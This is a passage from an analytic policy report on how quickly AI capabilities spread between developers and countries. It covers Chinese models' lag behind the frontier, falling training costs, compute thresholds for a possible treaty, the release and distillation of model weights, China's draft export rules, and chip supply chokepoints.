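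*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from the same week published in The Business Times, describes delays but doesn't estimate a lag. Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and a source said the launch could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. New American rules on renting chips abroad had made that loss more likely.

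Tom's Hardware credits Bloomberg with a different finding, that the rules had left data centres in Asia with spare computing capacity. It also cites Epoch for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but that figure almost certainly refers to Epoch's October result, which covered only cyber skills.

Longer intervals between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as competitive at release as the last. Suppose every Moonshot release matches a leading model that is four months old. If Moonshot released a model every six months, its lag would grow from four months to ten between releases, averaging seven. If it released one every twelve months, its lag would average ten months.

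China's lag as a country would be shorter than Moonshot's, because another Chinese company might release something better in the meantime. Gul sees China's "rotating cast of dozens" of developers as its main strength. But a shortage of chips or tighter controls on distillation would affect many of them at once, so they are less reliable as backups for one another than you might expect from their number.

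The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that the best Chinese models lag the frontier by roughly four to eight months, depending on the model and the test. The lag could plausibly reach nine months, but nobody had measured a lag that long by late November.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests can change a model's estimated lag behind the frontier by several months. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were two or three months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two with unpublished questions that developers could not have prepared for. V4 nearly matched the top American models in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software engineering.

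CAISI also found that the gap between the two countries was widening, while the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, showed it holding steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes this contrast and suggests that CAISI, as part of the US government, probably has a political agenda. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, but CAISI's use of unpublished questions is a strength of its method. The cyber score in its later comparison for Kimi K3 is less solid because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

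Other comparisons put the gap between American and Chinese models at only about 3%. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, whereas the gap had been 15% earlier in the year. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March.

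Late in November, however, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. The size of such a gap depends on how hard the questions are. If two models both answer most of a test's questions correctly, their scores will be close even if one is much better at problems the test leaves out. Measuring the gap in months partly avoids this problem, because it measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's score.

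Changes to an index can also look like changes in the models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index and the leading American model scored 60. Five months later, China's best model scored 47, and the gap between the two countries had doubled from nine points to eighteen. Chinese models had almost certainly not got worse. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in the meantime, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did slightly worse on the newly added tests, including one for how often a model makes things up. Some unknown part of the increase in the gap came from these tests.

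A developer can also be only a few months behind and still have a much less capable model. In the June figures, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model was already nine points ahead. When leaders improve quickly, a developer a few months behind may lack the abilities that worry governments most.

### National models built on foreign ones

A country can have its own AI model without being able to build a frontier model. In January 2025, CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese. Alibaba trained the original model, Qwen. DeepSeek then trained it further on the outputs of its own model, R1, and CyberAgent adapted the result for Japanese.

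AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first ones from scratch but later built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. One version from 2025 uses Alibaba's Qwen3.

In an older example, Epoch lists Stable Beluga 2, from the London company Stability AI, as a British model, but Stability made it by adapting Meta's Llama 2. It scored 116 on Epoch's index, compared with 113 for Llama 2. Companies in leading countries also build on foreign models. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one.

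Adapting a model takes skill and can make it much more useful for a particular language or job, but a developer that only adapts models depends on others for the next big improvement. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could keep the versions it had, but it would need another supplier or far more computing power to stay near the frontier. Counting every national model as a frontier capability would greatly exaggerate how many countries could make rapid progress on their own. The number of models on the market is even more misleading, since Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models in China alone.

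Companies that train their own models also differ in how independent they are. Reuters' sources say stronger defences against distillation have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, which suggests the two companies rely partly on American models. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3.

### More companies, the same two countries

The number of companies that can build models at any fixed level of capability has clearly grown since 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year, scored 126 on Epoch's index. By May 2026, at least nine American and Chinese companies had built models that scored higher. This is what the access effect predicts, but GPT-4 is now far from the frontier.

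Chinese developers have not come much closer to the frontier as it has advanced. In November 2023, Yi-34B, a strong Chinese model from 01.AI, scored 117, about nine points below GPT-4. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was about eight points below OpenAI's best model.

China has more companies near its own top level than before. CAISI reported in November 2025 that an increasing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier, and in May 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within two points of one another. The leaders also change, and 01.AI is no longer among them.

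Other countries show much less sign of growth. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 121 in April 2024, below GPT-4's score from thirteen months earlier. Epoch has no score for the version of Mistral Medium released in August 2025, so Mistral may now be closer to the frontier than the 2024 score suggests. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon-40B scored 104 in 2023, well below the Chinese and French models.

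The increase in companies may not last either. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China's AI industry needs to consolidate and could remain unprofitable until 2030. Mergers and failures would leave Beijing with fewer developers to supervise, even if the survivors were closer to the frontier.

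## Do falling training costs add new developers?

Many more companies can now match the original GPT-4, yet the best models still come from two countries. Pilz and colleagues explain that both can happen because the access effect lets more developers reach any given capability, while the performance effect lets the richest developers go further.

Their example has three groups of developers. Large investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that add AI to their products, spend a good deal but don't try to lead. Individuals, academics and small projects have very little to spend. An efficiency gain first lets the large investors train a model with some new ability. Later gains let secondary actors, and eventually individuals, train models with that ability, but by then the large investors have used the same gains to build something better.

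The example assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. In practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, so their lead could be larger than in the example. But a small developer can avoid most of the training cost if a leader publishes its weights.

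Leaders can also lose their advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a more accurate one would add little today. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once leaders reach it, they gain almost nothing from further efficiency, while followers keep getting closer. A treaty that capped training by leaders but not followers would have the same effect.

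### How fast is training getting cheaper?

Pilz and colleagues report that the number of calculations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Researchers disagree far more about how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves, with estimates ranging from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

The best-known estimate, about threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data, and estimated how much less of each a later model needed to reach the same error. Their estimate concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, a figure quoted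 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Barnett works. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason. MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached a given capability with the least training compute so far, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year.

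MIRI's method comes closer to measuring what matters for a treaty, which is how much it costs a follower to reproduce an old capability. But it can overstate progress in algorithms, because developers may tune a model to the tests that researchers use to measure capability. A follower that trained on a leader's outputs will also look very efficient, because its compute total leaves out the compute the leader used. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought this overestimated algorithmic progress.

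The estimated contribution of better algorithms can also depend on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this for image recognition. Early models could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to have contributed little. The same models might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes better algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the progress.

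At the other extreme, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. The figure may be low partly because much of the improvement comes from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. This would matter to new developers because they can easily copy a published algorithm but may struggle to obtain a rival's carefully prepared data.

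Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today. The table shows how long it would take for the cost to fall to $10 million at various rates of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the rate | Years until the cost is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 9.8 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6 times | A middle value, for comparison | 2.6 |
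| 16 times | Low end of MIRI's range | 1.7 |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's range | 1.1 |

If chips' performance per dollar also kept doubling every two years, the 4.2 years would shrink to 3.2. At the highest rate, cheaper chips would make almost no difference.

The true rate is probably severalfold a year. Epoch thinks it may be tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A government may have only one year, so it can't safely plan on having four.

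Many companies and most governments could afford $10 million. That figure covers only the compute for training, though. A developer also needs data, experiments and skilled engineers. Pilz and colleagues stress that access to a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. As the price of a capability falls, more actors could afford to develop it, but some will lack the staff and others will see no reason to when they can buy access.

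### The newest models are getting more expensive

While old capabilities get cheaper, the cost of staying at the frontier has risen steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that spending on the hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. If the trend continues, the largest cluster will cost $200 billion in 2030. This price is for the equipment, which a company can use for many models, so it's much higher than the cost of a single run.

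Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run today and a follower can spend $10 million. If efficiency triples every year, the follower can build today's $1 billion model in 4.2 years. If the leader's budget also triples every year, the leader will by then be spending about $100 billion and using methods 100 times as efficient. Building the leader's new model with today's methods would take 10,000 times as much compute as the old one.

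The follower's lag in time would also grow, from 2.1 years to 4.2 years if the leader's budget has been growing at the same rate until now. To keep the lag from growing, the follower would have to raise its spending as fast as the leader does.

But the leader's model would not be 10,000 times as good, because each increase in compute usually brings a smaller improvement than the last. Investors may also become less willing to fund larger clusters. In Epoch's conservative scenario, disappointing progress causes spending on the largest cluster to level off at about $30 billion. Followers could then narrow the gap by raising their own budgets, and the number of developers at the frontier might grow even if algorithms did not improve.

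### Do small developers get the same gains?

Pilz and colleagues' example assumes that efficiency improves equally for everyone, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that it improves more for large developers.

Researchers trained small language models with and without inventions from the past decade, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most individual inventions cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

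Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the difference comes from inventions that help more as models get larger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. In their tests, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the size of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated that all inventions together had made training about 3,360 times more efficient. Most of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

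By contrast, someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have seen as little as a 20-fold gain in a decade. Cheaper chips would have helped more, since under Moore's law chips improve about 32-fold over ten years.

This is reassuring about hobbyists training powerful models from scratch, but much less so about companies and states. DeepSeek-R1 took hundreds of millions of times more compute than those tiny runs, and more than the 2023 models for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the large gain. A well-funded follower far smaller than OpenAI can still be large enough to benefit from the best methods.

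The study also gives a reason why the threefold yearly gain since 2012 may exaggerate how quickly today's capabilities will get cheaper. Suppose the transformer were the only invention ever made, and its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. As developers trained larger transformers each year, researchers comparing them with LSTMs would measure rising efficiency, although nobody had discovered anything new. A developer who already used transformers would need just as much compute next year to reach today's capabilities. In a more realistic version of this example, Gundlach and colleagues measured yearly efficiency growth of about 63% against the LSTM and zero against an ordinary transformer.

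Their evidence has serious limits. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 extrapolate a trend to much larger models. They may not have found the best settings for the LSTM. They also left out inventions after 2023 and all of post-training, which MIRI's higher estimate includes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scale. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help a developer until it has enough compute to use them.

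If that is broadly right, a treaty that capped training runs would also slow the efficiency gains that undermine the cap. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some inventions show their value only in large tests, so researchers limited to small runs might never notice them. Governments might then need fewer restrictions on research than Barnett expects, although inventions that work well at small scale would still be a problem.

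### Should a compute threshold rise or fall?

A compute threshold in a treaty is meant to limit danger. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to keep falling as reaching that level takes less compute. The cost table shows how soon it would need to be a hundred times lower. Barnett thinks controls on compute would eventually become unworkable, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

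Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP would have covered roughly ten times as many models in 2025. In May of that year, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train. By about the same time, it had identified 33 above 10²⁵ FLOP.

If only the newest and most capable models are dangerous, the threshold should rise instead. A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counts two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and over 40 released in 2023. One solution is a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with more than, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far.

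The two kinds of threshold lead to very different forecasts. In 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass each under three scenarios. A model counts as notable if, for example, it sets a record or many researchers cite it.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
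| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 | 56 |

In the median scenario, the fixed threshold covers more than 200 models by 2030. Epoch believed xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. The number of models near the largest training run grows by only 11% a year, though Epoch calls the historical trend behind this figure weak. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch concludes that regulators with such rules will have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

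As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold. Better algorithms also let developers train equally dangerous models with less compute, so a treaty meant to cover every model above a given level of danger would have to lower its threshold and supervise still more models.

### What has happened so far

Epoch expected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its list of actual models ends in mid-2025, too early to test this forecast properly. The list includes two models estimated at above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch had too little information to estimate the compute of eight others on the list.

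The list is more useful for comparing the two kinds of threshold, because it names the models. Sorting them by developer gives the following totals.

| Threshold | Models | Companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, at 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 12 | 4 |
| Relative, at a tenth of Grok-3's compute | At least 6 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4 was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, in 2023. Two years later, seven American companies had trained models above that threshold, along with three Chinese companies, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 19 of the 33 models above it, so counting models greatly overstates how many developers a treaty would have to cover.

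The relative threshold leaves only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The eight models without estimates all came from OpenAI or Google, so including them could not add a company. The absence of Chinese companies is less certain. Epoch estimated from test scores that Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the cutoff of 4.6 × 10²⁵. When Epoch checked that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

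Neither count includes DeepSeek, which trained R1 with less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aramco passes the fixed threshold although it is not near the frontier. A treaty that relied on compute alone could therefore cover Aramco, an oil company, but miss DeepSeek, one of the most capable Chinese developers. A relative threshold would keep the number of parties small partly by excluding followers that build capable models with less compute.

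### Which dangers stay at a fixed level?

The capability level at which AI help with making a pathogen becomes dangerous probably stays fixed, since people do not become harder to infect as AI improves. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. Training compute can also be a poor guide to this danger. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period.

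The capability a model needs to carry out dangerous cyberattacks may rise over time. Large investors could use their better models to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. If defenders do this quickly and widely, and hospitals, banks and governments install the repairs, attackers will need a more capable model each year, and a threshold aimed at cyber risk could fall more slowly or even rise.

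A military or commercial race is different again, because the advantage comes from being ahead of a rival. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small lead can bring large rewards in direct contests. A treaty meant only to slow such a race could use a relative threshold that binds just the few developers near the front.

The hardest case is a model that people cannot control. If such a model becomes possible at a certain level of capability, the largest developers will probably reach that level first, and an agreement among them could prevent the model from being built for a while. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even if those developers chose not to build it, falling costs would keep making more developers able to. A treaty against this danger could start with a few companies in two countries, but it would have to keep expanding as training got cheaper.

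## What changes when model weights are released or copied?

Copying a model's weights spreads its capability all at once, whereas cheaper training spreads it gradually because each new developer still has to train a model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the cost of training an equally capable model will take almost seven years to fall to $500,000. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who already owns about $500,000 worth of chips may be able to run the model that day.

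Whoever receives the weights gets a finished model but not the means of building a better one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese companies that publish their weights keep their training data and training code private.

### The hardware a copy needs

A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models with around a trillion parameters or more, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has over two trillion. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would shrink a two-trillion-parameter model to one terabyte, usually with some loss of quality.

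The draft treaty allows up to sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1.28 terabytes, and a one-terabyte model would fit on unmonitored hardware. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes roughly 600 to 6,000 times as many chips.

Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. Governments could lower the size at which clusters are monitored, but they would then have to search for much smaller groups of chips. They wouldn't need to do this if the danger came only from running thousands of copies at once, or from giving a model a huge amount of computing time on each problem. Either would take a large cluster, which a treaty would already cover.

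### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors could watch a laboratory erase a dangerous model without knowing whether another copy existed. Ordinary training creates many copies, because developers run the weights on many chips at once and save versions along the way. Even tamper-proof records of the whole process would leave some doubt. Barnett points out that someone might extract the weights from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. An honest developer could therefore delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival that none remained.

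For this reason, Barnett would have governments monitor how a developer uses its chips after training such a model, even if it never publishes the weights. Governments would also have to watch for leaks, though a copy might have leaked before they started. They might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further if the developer had shared them with only a few partners, but they would have almost no chance after thousands of downloads.

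### Whom each route would bind

Weights or abilities can pass from one developer to others by deliberate release, theft or distillation. An agreement would have to bind different people in each case.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Whom an agreement would have to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The exact model, available to anyone | Developers able to build such a model |
| Theft | The exact model, at first for the thief alone | Developers, who must protect their weights, and governments that might steal them |
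| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, after more training | Companies that sell or resell access, and developers that train on the answers |

Deliberate release is the easiest to regulate because an identifiable company has to decide to do it. Theft is harder because a promise not to steal is difficult to verify, and a government could use a stolen model in secret. But countries with leading developers could reduce the risk of theft by requiring those developers to improve their security, which doesn't need other countries' agreement.

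A company that distils a model still needs chips, engineers and a model of its own to start from, so distillation is slower and less complete than copying the weights. The new model may also lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even harmless answers about programming and cyber defence could teach another model skills useful for attacks.

### The dispute over distillation

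American officials and companies spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese laboratories of stealing AI capabilities, mostly through distillation rather than by stealing weights. The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

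In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's Ministry of Commerce called US accusations of AI theft groundless and a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as an excuse to suppress Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The charge of double standards has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites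 a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its own.

The laboratories have said much less. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, but declined to comment on the September advisory. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

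Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported on 23 July that when American officials first accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, outside researchers complained that there was no evidence. More evidence has since appeared in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, which describes 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users to extract hidden reasoning (the record a model makes as it works through a problem) from OpenAI's models. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort. But the attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July, when Kimi K3 already existed, so they cannot explain how good that model was. OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded.

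Nobody has published a measurement of how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. That share affects how many independent developers there are. If the American agencies are right, American companies could slow several followers at once by guarding their models' answers. If distillation is only a useful supplement, those followers would continue without it, and a treaty would have to deal with them directly.

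Better defences against distillation may help to settle the question. Anthropic said on 12 October that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Z.ai did not immediately respond. OpenAI says updated safeguards cut the success rate of attempts to recover its models' hidden reasoning from 54% to 0.2% in an internal test.

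Each company tested its own defences, and both focused on hidden reasoning. Distillers can still learn from ordinary answers, and Tom's Hardware notes that some buy records of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. Distillers also keep any data they collected earlier.

### Does a release make every downloader a party?

Although millions of people may download a model, few developers can produce a leading one, so a rule on release could bind a handful of companies through two governments, those of the United States and China. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the up-to-date open models. That slightly overstates their share, since OpenAI and Google also publish some, but the Chinese government could clearly cut off much of the supply.

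Developers who build on a downloaded model, such as AI Singapore, also depend on others for the next generation. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 with some government funding as Japan's largest model, but it turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

Downloaders do not have to sign a treaty that prevents dangerous releases. But if a dangerous model is released anyway, governments have to control what downloaders do with it.

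Controlling a model after its weights are released or copied is especially hard because adapting it takes little computing power. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new data. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident. Licences offer little protection, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. Safety tests before release therefore have to cover what the model could do after someone modifies it.

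No one can recall a published model, so the risk of a bad release also accumulates over time. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, independently of the others and of earlier years. With two developers, the chance of at least one such release in ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With ten developers, it is about 63%. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why adding a few developers can matter far more than adding a few million users.

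### The case for American and Chinese rules

In June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models were an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Both governments see open models as good for innovation, and both could face a public backlash if an open model caused a disaster. Researchers in either country can also download and test the other's models, so neither side has to rely on the other's word or admit foreign inspectors.

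Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group that meets regularly to share concerns and good practice. It might later agree on standards for high-risk open models, and eventually on abilities that no model should have. They acknowledge that each side could be tempted to use safety standards against the other. China values open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, while American officials worry about losing influence over the models the world builds on.

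Easy inspection is an advantage of released weights, but it comes only after publication. American researchers could quickly discover that a new Chinese model fell short of an agreed standard, though by then neither government could withdraw it. To prevent the release, someone would have to test the weights before publication, and each side would again have to trust the other's laboratories or let outsiders in.

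Inspection would be most useful if the two countries started early, with standards strict enough that a breach would be embarrassing but not catastrophic. They could then learn how well each side kept its promises before breaches became more dangerous. A rule limited to open models could reduce misuse without doing much to slow a race, because closed models are usually more capable.

### Beijing attaches conditions to release

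China has already begun to regulate what its companies publish. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Some observers took this as unconditional support for open source, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that a standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

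On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the most advanced models, including their weights. A model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it had at least two trillion parameters
- it ranked among the world's top ten on one of several measures

No released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by 20 October, but four had passed the second, according to ChinaTalk. Developers could avoid the second by making their models slightly smaller. The third test is vague enough to cover many models because rankings often disagree. The draft would also ban exports of some AI tools for cyberattacks and of models trained on what China calls "core data".

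These controls may be lighter than they sound. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, says the ministries plan automatic licences for open-source releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

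One duty, to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, took effect immediately, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it remains unsettled which activities count. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said both companies had completed registration and could release their models openly.

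Some companies have become more cautious about what they release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. One reason for concern was a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Finding those hackers could require police in many places, but Beijing can regulate DeepSeek without other governments' help.

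China's draft shows that a government can put conditions on release without a treaty. But its purposes include protecting Chinese technology as well as preventing harm, so Beijing might restrict a safe model that gave China an advantage and approve a riskier one that did not. For an agreement, Washington and Beijing would need to use the same test of how dangerous a model is.

### What recipients would lose

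Restrictions on releasing model weights would harm people who had no part in negotiating them. Open models give customers an alternative to a few expensive American services and let them run AI on their own computers without sending their data abroad. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026, dozens of startups urged the Trump administration to think carefully before banning or strictly limiting foreign models.

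Some governments also see open models as a route to independence. *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the report by Özcan and colleagues, says the French company Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain AI sovereignty. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing their best models, Mistral would have a larger market and more reason to publish its own. France would then have to join the agreement if Mistral could build a model as dangerous as those the two powers were withholding.

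Countries that only adapt foreign models have only part of this independence. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing has made clear it can shut off the outflow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers publish a model only with credible evidence that they can control its risks. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness as long as most models passed this test. But as models improved, more of them would probably fail, and countries without their own developers would fall further behind. Those countries would have good reason to ask for a say in the tests, or for supervised access to the models that leading countries withheld.

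## Which supply chokepoints remain, and are they weakening?

Rules on publishing weights would not stop a determined government from training a model of its own. But it would need thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of such chips and the equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, has since extended its controls to memory and rented computing power.

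### From the printing machine to the data centre

Chipmakers use light to print chip patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, describe the two main types of advanced machine. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

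A fabrication plant, or fab, uses these machines to make logic chips, which do the calculations. Packaging then joins each logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. The table draws on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), on Epoch AI for the designers, and on the Carnegie Endowment (2026) for the data centres.

| Stage | Who holds it | What a state could deny | What it could monitor |
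|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML is the only maker of EUV machines | New machines | Where each machine goes |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging | Production for unapproved customers | How many AI chips leave each plant |
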